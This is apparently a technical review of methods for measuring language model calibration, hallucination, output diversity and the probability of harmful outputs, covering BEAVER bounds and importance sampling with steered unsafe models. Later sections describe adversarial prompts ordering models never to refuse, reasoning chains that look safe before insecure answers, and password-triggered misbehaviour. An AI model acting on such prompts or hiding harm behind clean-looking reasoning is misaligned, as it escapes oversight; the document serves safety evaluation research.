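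Accuracy accounts for part of the good scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 just by stating 82.7% confidence on every question. A quarter of the questions were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The stronger models stated 25% confidence on these but were right far more often, so the answer options probably contained clues to the correct answer.

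Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. In a chart-reading quiz from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro stated almost the same average confidence, 97.9% and 97.8%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.3%. The quiz has only 34 underlying questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Gemini's 13.5-point gap between confidence and accuracy is large for a model that did so well on ConfidenceBench.

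### What post-training does to calibration

Developers train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to compare six open-weight models before and after post-training. They measured confidence by the probabilities of the answer tokens.

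| Model | Accuracy, before / after | ECE, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% / 69.1% | 0.07 / 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% / 79.3% | 0.06 / 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% / 73.0% | 0.04 / 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% / 83.2% | 0.04 / 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% / 58.1% | 0.06 / 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% / 74.5% | 0.10 / 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated. Average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22, and most of the rise remained when the post-trained models answered without the usual chat format. The 4B Gemma model's ECE is about what a model with its accuracy would get if it gave every chosen answer a probability of 1. (The paper describes the calculation as covering all four options of each question, but values this high make sense only for the chosen option.)

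*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why base models are calibrated. The loss in text prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model answers questions with two possible answers, and puts 70% on its preferred answer but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.696, and lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce this to 0.673. Training should find such an easy improvement, as long as the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer.

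They tested this by sampling 50 responses to each question, grouping them by meaning and using the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one model family, fine-tuning on example answers caused little miscalibration. Most of it came from preference training, whose objective doesn't reward accurate probabilities.

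Step-by-step reasoning caused the opposite error in base models. On school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. Disagreement between samples therefore made the models look less reliable than their most common answers were.

Post-training doesn't have to damage calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports that using the model's own token probabilities as the reward improved calibration on maths and multiple-choice tests without reducing accuracy.

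### Unstable answers

An evaluator needs the correct answers to measure calibration, but can still check without them whether a model's answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. Comparing the exact text can overstate the disagreement. Suppose a model answers "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 30% and "The capital of France is Paris" 30%. The entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, is 1.09 nats, although the model always gives the same city.

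Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. If each token in a 20-token sentence has a probability of 90%, the whole sentence has a probability of only 12%, even if every alternative would have meant the same thing.

Semantic entropy removes the variation in wording by grouping the answers before calculating the entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other, which a second language model judged. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls into group $k$, the version that needs only the sampled text is

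$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

If ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2 by meaning, their entropy is 1.03 nats. The entropy is 2.30 nats if all ten answers differ in meaning and 0 if they all mean the same thing, even if all of them are wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change for no good reason. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the correct mutation and sometimes a similar one. They tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on trivia, general knowledge, biology, search queries and maths problems. Semantic entropy, which is computed over the meanings of answers, was higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy over exact text. The models are old, but the method remains a standard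 baseline.

The grouping can separate compatible answers. For a question about when a broadcaster launched its digital service, some answers gave the year and others the full date. The method put them in separate groups and reported a confabulation. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) describes a variant that replaces the yes-or-no grouping with degrees of similarity, which may help in such cases.

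A question with several correct answers can also produce high entropy. If someone asks for a prime number below ten and the model gives 2, 3, 5 and 7 equally often, the entropy is 1.39 nats even though every answer is right. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that when answers are wrong, the entropy score can't be used to distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to pass information through the network.

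Ten samples can easily miss a less common answer, but taking more requires a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for more efficient estimates. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. Another approach, which *SEReDeEP* (2025) builds on, trains a simple linear model to predict the semantic entropy from the network's internal activations. This takes only one run of the network but requires access to those activations.

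### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues excluded consistent errors from the start. A model that learned a popular misconception from its training data may repeat it in all ten samples. The entropy is then zero, just as it is when the model consistently gives a correct answer.

Later studies show that models often repeat the same hallucination across samples. In a pilot study with Llama 3 8B on general-knowledge questions, *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of hallucinations were word-for-word identical across ten samples. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) used a looser condition, counting answers with the same meaning. The share of hallucinated queries with a semantic entropy of zero ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries, so the method misses nearly all hallucinations in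 material like those summaries.

For queries with zero semantic entropy, token probabilities help identify hallucinations on some datasets but not on others. *From Tokens to Semantics* compared a measure of token uncertainty between hallucinated and correct answers to such queries. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the hallucinated answers fell below the median for correct answers. With an uninformative measure, about 50% would fall below it.

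*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* proposes training the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain, so that more of its errors become visible. But an evaluator who does this is no longer testing the original model, and the answers may still all agree when the model is confidently wrong.

No calculation on the output distribution alone can detect every error. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) points out that semantic entropy depends only on the model's own distribution. If a country moved its capital tomorrow, a model that always names the old one would keep the same distribution and entropy, but all its answers would be wrong. To find the error, an evaluator has to compare the answers with an outside source.

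### Loss of variety

For an open-ended request, agreement between samples can be a failure, because someone who asks for ten slogans wants ten different ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users. They compared the responses' embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones.

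In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, vocabulary and format. Using responses from the original study, they measured the similarity of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs were above 0.8. The original study's same-request pairs were above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic, vocabulary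 and format don't explain the whole effect, but a similarity of 0.7 is not evidence that two responses contain the same idea.

Schaeffer and colleagues also used a language model to label the ideas in 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. River metaphors appeared in 80.5% of the responses. The researchers measured variety by the effective number of ideas, $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy. The 5-3-2 split has an effective number of 2.8, slightly below three because the groups are unequal. Among the 617 responses that settled on one metaphor, the effective number was only 1.86. That is very little variety, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people do so when given the same request.

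A later study, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026), includes a human comparison, though for different requests. It used 390 prompts in 13 languages from a public dataset with about three volunteer answers per prompt, and sampled 50 responses per prompt from each of 23 open-weight models.

| Answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| One model, sampled repeatedly | 0.857 |
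| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Comparing the first row with the last isn't fair, because one person who answered the same question 50 times would probably also repeat themselves. The second row is a fairer comparison, and it shows that different models' responses resemble each other more than different people's do. The models' responses were about four times as long as the human ones, which might have raised their similarity. But when Davey and colleagues cut every response to 500 characters, the gap in similarity between one model and different people hardly changed.

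Low similarity can be a fault too. In Basque, human answers were more alike than answers from different models. This may be partly because the smallest models produced incoherent text in some languages, and incoherent responses don't resemble each other.

The prompt also affects how much variety appears. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable responses. The embeddings spread out considerably, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase may be due to chance. A measurement with one prompt therefore doesn't show how much variety a model can produce.

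### Changes under rewording

If two wordings of a question mean the same thing, the model should give the same distribution of answers to both. Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions $P$ and $Q$ are:

$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a \lvert P(a) - Q(a) \rvert$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Suppose that two wordings of a question about the capital of Australia give these results:

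| Answer | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 60% | 50% |
| Sydney | 30% | 20% |
| Melbourne | 10% | 30% |

The distance is 0.2, so the rewording changes the probability of any set of answers by at most 20 percentage points. Canberra is the most likely answer both times, so a test based only on the most likely answer would show no change, even though Melbourne has become three times as likely.

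The answers have to be grouped by meaning here as well. If one wording produces "Canberra" and the other "The capital is Canberra", the distance between the exact texts is 1, even though the answers mean the same thing. Small samples also differ by chance. Two batches of ten answers to the first wording would differ by about 0.2 on average, as much as the real difference between the wordings. With 1,000 answers in each batch, the average would be about 0.02.

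A model's output distribution can also shift depending on who appears to be speaking. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models whether a proposed answer to a question was correct, presenting the same answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. On average, the models gave "true" a probability 0.158 higher when the answer appeared as their own. With only two outcomes, the total variation distance is the difference in this probability. Presenting the answer as the user's also lowered the expected calibration error by 0.098 on average, so this shift accounts for some of the overconfidence in post-trained models.

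Deciding which changes to an input shouldn't affect the output can be hard. Levy and colleagues tested robustness by replacing words with substitutes whose embedding similarity to the original was at least 0.65. Such embeddings often place opposites like "good" and "bad" close together, because they occur in similar sentences. If a replacement reverses the meaning of a film review, the classifier should change its output. Robustness in these tests differed between positive and negative sentences, which a single average would hide.

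*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear under an equivalent wording of the prompt from errors that persist under every wording. If an error disappears, the model evidently had the knowledge, and a better prompt may be enough to fix it. The paper calls the persistent errors "confabulation", but Farquhar and colleagues use that word for unstable errors, so it is easy to misread the results when comparing the two papers.

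### How temperature changes the distribution

Temperature is a sampling setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. At temperature $T$, the software raises each next-token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The table shows the effect on three answers of one token each:

| Temperature | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65.8%, 23.7%, 10.5% | 0.85 |
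| 1 | 50%, 30%, 20% | 1.03 |
| 2 | 41.5%, 32.2%, 26.3% | 1.08 |

As the sampling temperature approaches zero, a model gives its most likely answer nearly every time and the entropy of its outputs approaches zero, although its weights and knowledge haven't changed. Suppose the model gives its most likely answer a probability of 50% at temperature 1, and that answer is right on half of such questions. The model is then calibrated at temperature 1, overconfident at 0.5 and underconfident at 2. A score for calibration, entropy or variety therefore holds only for the temperature at which it was measured.

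Developers also use this effect to correct overconfidence. In temperature scaling, a common method according to *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), they choose the temperature at which confidence best matches accuracy on questions with known answers. This doesn't change the order of the options, so it can't correct a wrong first choice. Because the same temperature applies to every question, it also can't correct both overconfidence about law and underconfidence about arithmetic in the same model.

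Other sampling settings have similar effects. Jiang and colleagues and Davey and colleagues both used top-p sampling at 0.9 for their main results. At each step, this keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. It removes many of the model's rarest responses, so the full distributions are probably somewhat more varied than the published similarities suggest.

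## Bounding and estimating the probability of a bad output

Entropy and calibration describe a whole output distribution, but a safety question usually concerns only the responses that break some rule. For one prompt, the quantity to bound or estimate is $P$ from the opening section, the total probability of all complete responses that an oracle accepts. The probability of a bad output is $1 - P$.

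Nobody can calculate $P$ by listing every response, since a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens allows more than $10^{165}$ responses of 32 tokens. Sampling rarely produces unlikely responses, but they matter when a model handles many queries. If a model gives a harmful response once in a million queries, a service with a million queries a day will produce one a day on average.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and had a judge model label the responses. The table gives the share of requests that produced harmful output.

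| Model | One response, always taking the likeliest token | At least one of 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The figures in the last column may be too high, because the judge can mistake harmless responses for harmful ones. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, these errors alone would make 63% of the requests appear to produce harmful output. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's responses.

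### How BEAVER bounds the probability

Wadhwa and colleagues' verifier, BEAVER, searches possible responses systematically instead of drawing them at random. It stores what it finds in a token trie, a tree that starts from the empty response and adds one token with each branch. Running the model once on the prompt and a partial response, called a forward pass, gives the probability of every possible next token. The probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the probabilities along the path to it.

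The outer ends of the tree form the frontier. Each end is a response that the oracle has accepted, a response that it has rejected, or a sequence that is still unresolved. Expanding a partial response only divides its probability among its continuations, so the probabilities on the frontier always add up to 1. If the accepted responses have a total probability of $a$ and the rejected ones a total of $v$, then

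$$a \ \le\ P\ \le\ 1 - v$$

The gap between the limits is the total probability of the unresolved sequences, which could all turn out acceptable or all turn out bad. BEAVER always examines the most likely unresolved sequence next. The limits are valid after every step, so an evaluator can stop at any time.

Suppose the first token can be A, B or C, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. After A, the response has a 90% chance of ending, and the oracle accepts the finished response. After B, it has a 50% chance of ending, and the oracle rejects the finished response.

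| Forward pass | New sequences | Accepted | Rejected | Unresolved | Range for $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on the prompt alone | A 0.6, B 0.3, C 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2, after A | A ends 0.54, A continues 0.06 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.54 to 1 |
| 3, after B | B ends 0.15, B continues 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.54 to 0.85 |

If at least 90% of responses must pass, three forward passes are enough to prove that the model fails this requirement on this prompt, whatever the unresolved sequences contain. If an evaluator instead sampled 100 responses and found 85 acceptable, they could not yet rule out a 90% pass rate at 95% confidence, even though sampling would have taken at least 200 forward passes.

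The search normally continues until no unresolved sequence has a probability above a tolerance $\epsilon$. Any method that builds the tree one forward pass at a time must expand every partial response with a probability above $\epsilon$ to reach that point. BEAVER expands no others, so it reaches the tolerance in the fewest possible passes. Fewer than $1/\epsilon$ partial responses of any given length can have a probability above $\epsilon$, because their probabilities add up to at most 1. With a tolerance of 0.001 and responses of 32 tokens, the search therefore takes fewer than 32,000 passes, regardless of vocabulary size.

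A rule can reach the tolerance quickly without reaching a verdict quickly. Wadhwa and colleagues also tried a rule that favours branches where violations have already been found. For one model and task, they used it to show that 105 prompts failed the 90% requirement, compared with 103 for BEAVER's rule, but it needed 30% more forward passes.

For some oracles, later tokens can't undo a violation, so BEAVER can reject a partial response and all its continuations. In Wadhwa and colleagues' small example, a model writes shell commands, and the oracle rejects any response that contains `rm` (which deletes files), `chmod` (which changes permissions) or the path of the password file. If BEAVER checks only complete responses, the range after eight forward passes is 0.58 to 0.91. If it rejects the two commands as soon as they appear, the upper limit falls to 0.83 and the search needs three fewer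 passes.

### Results on five open-weight models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on three tasks:

- **Privacy.** The model sees five names with their email addresses, then a sixth name. A response fails if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the leaked Enron emails.
- **Secure code.** The model continues a C or C++ file from just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure. A response fails if the code matches one of the benchmark's patterns for insecure code.
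- **Toxicity.** The model continues a provocative sentence. A response fails if a classifier scores any part of it, read from the start, at 0.5 or more for toxicity.

Each of the 300 prompts per task also contained adversarial instructions, such as an order never to refuse, so the results describe models under attack rather than in ordinary use. BEAVER labels a prompt "risky" if the upper limit on $P$ is below 0.9 and "safe" if the lower limit is at least 0.9. This definition of safety is generous, because a prompt that leads to a violation in 9% of responses can count as safe.

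For comparison, Wadhwa and colleagues built a sampling verifier that is also sound. It draws complete responses and adds the probability of each distinct one to the total for accepted responses or the total for rejected ones. The table gives the number of prompts out of 300.

| Model | Secure code: risky / safe / undecided | Undecided with sampling | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided | Undecided with sampling |
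|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 183 | 54 / 142 / 104 | 158 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 174 | 281 / 1 / 18 | 248 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 207 | 262 / 0 / 38 | 268 |
| Qwen3-30B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 176 | 93 / 74 / 133 | 232 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 149 | 279 / 1 / 20 | 266 |

On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the sampling verifier and used less than a quarter of the forward passes. On secure code, it certified 1.2 times as many. On privacy, where the likely responses are few and short, the two methods reached almost the same verdicts, but sampling used 13 times as many passes because it kept drawing the same addresses.

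Part of the large difference on toxicity probably comes from the early check. BEAVER rejects all continuations of a toxic beginning at once, while the sampling verifier subtracts only the probability of the one response it drew. A sampling verifier with the same early check would have been a fairer comparison.

An evaluator who accepts a statistical answer could also settle many of these prompts with a few samples. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, violations make up at least 68% of the probability on average. If three of five sampled responses are toxic, the evaluator can rule out a 90% pass rate at 99% confidence. Those five samples take at most 160 forward passes. BEAVER used 595 on average, although it keeps running after reaching a verdict. For prompts like these, BEAVER's main advantage is that its verdicts are certain.

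The undecided prompts are harder to search. The next table gives results for Qwen3-4B with a larger budget, which was enough for every prompt to reach the tolerance.

| Tolerance | Secure code: undecided | Average gap | Forward passes | Toxicity: undecided | Average gap | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 176 | 0.393 | 219 | 118 | 0.268 | 82 |
| 0.001 | 143 | 0.247 | 1,161 | 103 | 0.224 | 561 |
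| 0.0001 | 99 | 0.153 | 6,126 | 95 | 0.178 | 4,068 |

Each tenfold reduction in the tolerance takes five to seven times as many forward passes, and on secure code it removes a little under 40% of the gap. To prove a violation rate below one in 1,000, a developer would need a gap smaller than 0.001. If the trend on secure code continued, this would take about ten more tenfold reductions and millions of times as much computation. So although worries about rare failures motivate the method, it can rarely prove that failures are rare when a model has many ways to word its response. On the privacy task, which was much easier, the same model's average gap was only 0.004.

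The problem is worse for longer responses. If each token has a probability of 80%, a response falls below a tolerance of 0.001 after 31 tokens. A 300-token response would need an average token probability of nearly 98% to stay above it. Wadhwa and colleagues capped responses at 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks, and counted a response cut off at the cap as complete, so a model that opens with a long disclaimer and then writes something harmful can pass.

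The guarantees also assume sampling at temperature 1 and depend entirely on the oracle. In the privacy task, a response fails if it contains any address on the list, even if the model copied the address from the prompt or guessed it from the pattern of the other five. The verdicts for that task therefore prove results only about the appearance of listed addresses, and may overstate how much private information the models have memorised.

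### From one prompt to a distribution of prompts

The result for one prompt doesn't show how the model handles others. To cover more prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues generated between 4,096 and 10,000 combinations of requests and adversarial instructions for each task, and drew the 300 test prompts from these at random. The bound for each prompt is certain, and they then used a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval to bound the share of risky prompts in the whole collection.

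For Qwen3-4B on the privacy task, BEAVER certified 153 of 300 prompts as risky, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 57%. For every model, at least 42% of the privacy prompts and 27% of the secure-code prompts are risky. On toxicity, the lower bound ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B. The upper ends of these intervals limit only the share of prompts that BEAVER would certify as risky. The true share of risky prompts could be higher because BEAVER counts undecided prompts as not risky.

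These shares apply to the generated collection, not to the requests users send. The privacy prompts, for example, all come from a single adversarial persona with 20 optional extra instructions.

The same method can test whether a model's chain of reasoning predicts its answer. A reasoning model writes this chain before answering, and people often judge the model's safety by reading it. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each of 10 prompts per task and used BEAVER to bound the probability that the answer following each chain passes.

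| Model | Task | Chains that looked safe | Followed by a risky answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Toxicity | 103 | 6 (5.8%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Secure code | 49 | 11 (22%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | Toxicity | 301 | 9 (3.0%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | Secure code | 164 | 80 (49%) |

In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the chain passed the check because its code stopped before the insecure line, which the answer then added. The secure-code figures in these cases therefore reflect incomplete code rather than a model planning one thing and doing another. Someone reading the chain would still have missed the problem.

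The toxicity results also show how hard it is to certify good behaviour. Only one of the 301 Qwen chains containing a decision to refuse led to an answer that BEAVER could certify as safe. A model can phrase a refusal in many ways, and when each phrasing has a probability below the tolerance, BEAVER leaves most of the probability unresolved.

### A bound that can show danger but not safety

Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree but add up the probabilities of only the harmful responses they find. This sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful response, because any they missed would only increase it.

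In the example with A, B and C, finding the bad response that starts with B shows that the probability of harm is at least 0.15, but gives no upper limit, because the other 85% could be harmful too. BEAVER also counts the acceptable response that starts with A, which shows that the probability of harm is at most 0.46. A method that never counts acceptable responses can prove that a model is dangerous, but a lower bound of zero from such a method is no evidence that the model is safe.

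Leaving out acceptable responses lets the search concentrate on those likely to be harmful. Nazeri and colleagues first take 64 harmful and 64 harmless example responses to the prompt and compute a "harmful direction", which is the difference between the model's average internal activations on the two sets. The search then favours partial responses that are likely and whose activations point in that direction. If the direction is misleading, the search will find fewer harmful responses, but the bound will still be valid.

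The table gives results at temperature 1, with the model restricted to its ten most likely tokens at each step and 1,000 generated tokens for each method.

| Request | Model | Guaranteed lower bound on harm | Clopper-Pearson interval from samples (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive, for a stated peaceful purpose | Phi-4 | $2.3 \times 10^{-14}$ | 0 to 26.4% |
| Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | $4.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0 to 5.2% |
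| Software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | $7.9 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0 to 9.2% |
| Ways to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | $1.8 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 to 10.2% |

Sampling found no harmful responses, so the search adds information, but the true probabilities are still very uncertain. For the bomb request, the probability could be anywhere from about one in 2 million to one in 20. The first lower bound in the table is about one in 44 trillion. A true probability that small would be negligible, but a lower bound can't show that the true probability is that small.

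The definition of "harmful" also matters. For three of the four requests, the oracle only checked whether the response contained a word from a short list. One flagged response warned that hacking is illegal, then named a common package for network tasks.

Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own implementation of this method and ran it on 50 prompts per task, with the same budget per prompt as BEAVER. On secure code, it certified 12 prompts as risky for Qwen3-4B and 13 for Gemma-3-12B, while BEAVER certified 19 and 18. On toxicity, it certified 6 and 20, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47. Nazeri and colleagues applied the one-sided method at several temperatures, which is an advantage over BEAVER, whose published guarantees hold only at temperature 1.

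### Estimating harm with an unsafe version of the model

If an evaluator can do without a guarantee, importance sampling can estimate probabilities that ordinary sampling would miss. The evaluator draws responses from a second model $q$ that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the difference. With $k$ responses $x_i$, and $h(x_i)$ equal to 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

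$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Suppose the only harmful response has a probability of 0.0001 in the target model and 0.1 in the unsafe one. In 500 draws from the unsafe model, it appears about 50 times, and each appearance is weighted by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.0001, which matches the response's probability in the target model. If the 500 responses were drawn from the target model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

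The estimate is correct on average as long as the unsafe model can produce every harmful response that the target can. But a single estimate can be far too low. Suppose a second harmful response has a probability of 0.0009 in the target but only 0.00001 in the unsafe model. The true probability of harm is now 0.001, but 500 draws have a 99.5% chance of missing the second response. The estimate then stays near 0.0001, and the evaluator has no sign that anything is missing. In the other 0.5% of cases, the estimate jumps to about 0.18.

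The unsafe model therefore has to fail in the same ways as the target. Angell and colleagues create one by steering, which means adding a vector to the target model's internal activations. The vector is the difference between the average activations on unsafe and safe examples. To bring the steered model closer to the target, they mix its token probabilities with the target's at each step, and switch to the target completely after a certain number of tokens.

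Both changes limit how much one response can distort the estimate. If the target contributes a share $\alpha$ of the mixture, each token before the switch multiplies the correction by at most $1/\alpha$, and tokens after the switch leave it unchanged. But these factors compound, so with an equal mixture and a switch after 20 tokens, a single response could in principle still count as about a million.

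Angell and colleagues choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point using 10% of the requests. They then estimate the probability of harm for each request from 1,000 responses and compare it with the rate among 10,000 ordinary samples. The two estimates generally agreed, and Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. The method also matched or beat ordinary sampling for sycophancy and hallucination, with the largest advantage where the behaviour was rarest. Each of those tests had only 20 prompts, however.

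The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates. If a request has a true rate of 0.0001, 10,000 samples contain one harmful response on average. Observing exactly one gives a 95% interval of about 0.0000025 to 0.00056 for the rate. Angell and colleagues excluded requests that produced no harmful response in 10,000 samples, so the comparison couldn't show whether their estimates for those requests were too high. One of their published estimates is $5 \times 10^{-12}$, which is too small to check with any feasible number of ordinary samples.

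Steering requires access to the weights, so outsiders can't use this method on a closed model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem for models that evaluators can only query.

### Rare outputs across random inputs

In the methods so far, the prompt is fixed and the response is random. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) instead study random inputs to models that always choose the most likely next token. They ask how often such an input makes the model output one particular token.

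The researchers used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or Python tokens. Each token in an input was drawn independently of the others. For each combination of model and input type, they ran the model on $2^{32}$ inputs (about 4.3 billion) to get reference probabilities, then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

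| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Independent token gradient importance sampling | Makes input tokens more common if they raise the target's score on average, treating each position separately |
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | Changes one input token at a time in a random walk that favours whole inputs with a high target score |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | Splits the final activations into two uncorrelated parts, then recombines parts from different inputs |
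| Gaussian logit difference | Fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score |

The first two methods search for inputs that produce the target token. The other two extrapolate from ordinary inputs without needing to find one that does. Quadratic logit decomposition splits each activation into two parts and can recombine the parts of 65,536 observed activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It assumes that the two parts are independent, but parts can be uncorrelated without being independent.

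Wu and Hilton scored each estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by the loss

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln \frac{p}{q} - 1$$

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of only 1.4. This suits a safety test, where missing a danger is usually worse than a false alarm.

Both importance-sampling methods did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. The gradient method was best on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

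These scores are somewhat optimistic because they depend on true probabilities that an auditor of a real model wouldn't have. Many raw estimates were zero, for which the loss is undefined, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other target tokens.

The case for extrapolation is that a search can fail completely even when the probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into a 256-bit code. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that code's probability, about $2^{-256}$. A model that behaves badly only after receiving a secret password could pose a similar problem, although its failures wouldn't look random.

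*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no input that produces the target, so its estimate is zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability, because activations in language models contain extreme values and remain dependent even after the method has removed their correlations. The paper instead breaks the rare event into a chain of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities, like the multi-level splitting described earlier for image classifiers.

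This work is still far from testing for harmful behaviour in a deployed model. The 2024 experiments covered only a single output token, which a developer could block, and used small models with unrealistic inputs. Wu and Hilton acknowledge both limits and suggest that another language model could generate more realistic inputs or judge longer outputs.

### Forecasting rare behaviour at deployment scale

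Even a precise estimate for one prompt may not hold for a slightly different wording. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 rewrite 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without attempting a jailbreak. Some rewrites changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful of the 25 wordings.

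Developers therefore want to know how bad the worst of many future queries will be. Let $Q$ be the probability that a query produces harm, and $F(\tau)$ the share of queries for which $Q$ is at most $\tau$. If $n$ future queries are independent draws from the same distribution, the probability that at least one exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

For example, suppose 99.9% of queries have at most a 1% chance of producing harm. The chance that at least one query exceeds this limit is 63% among 1,000 queries and almost 100% among 10,000.

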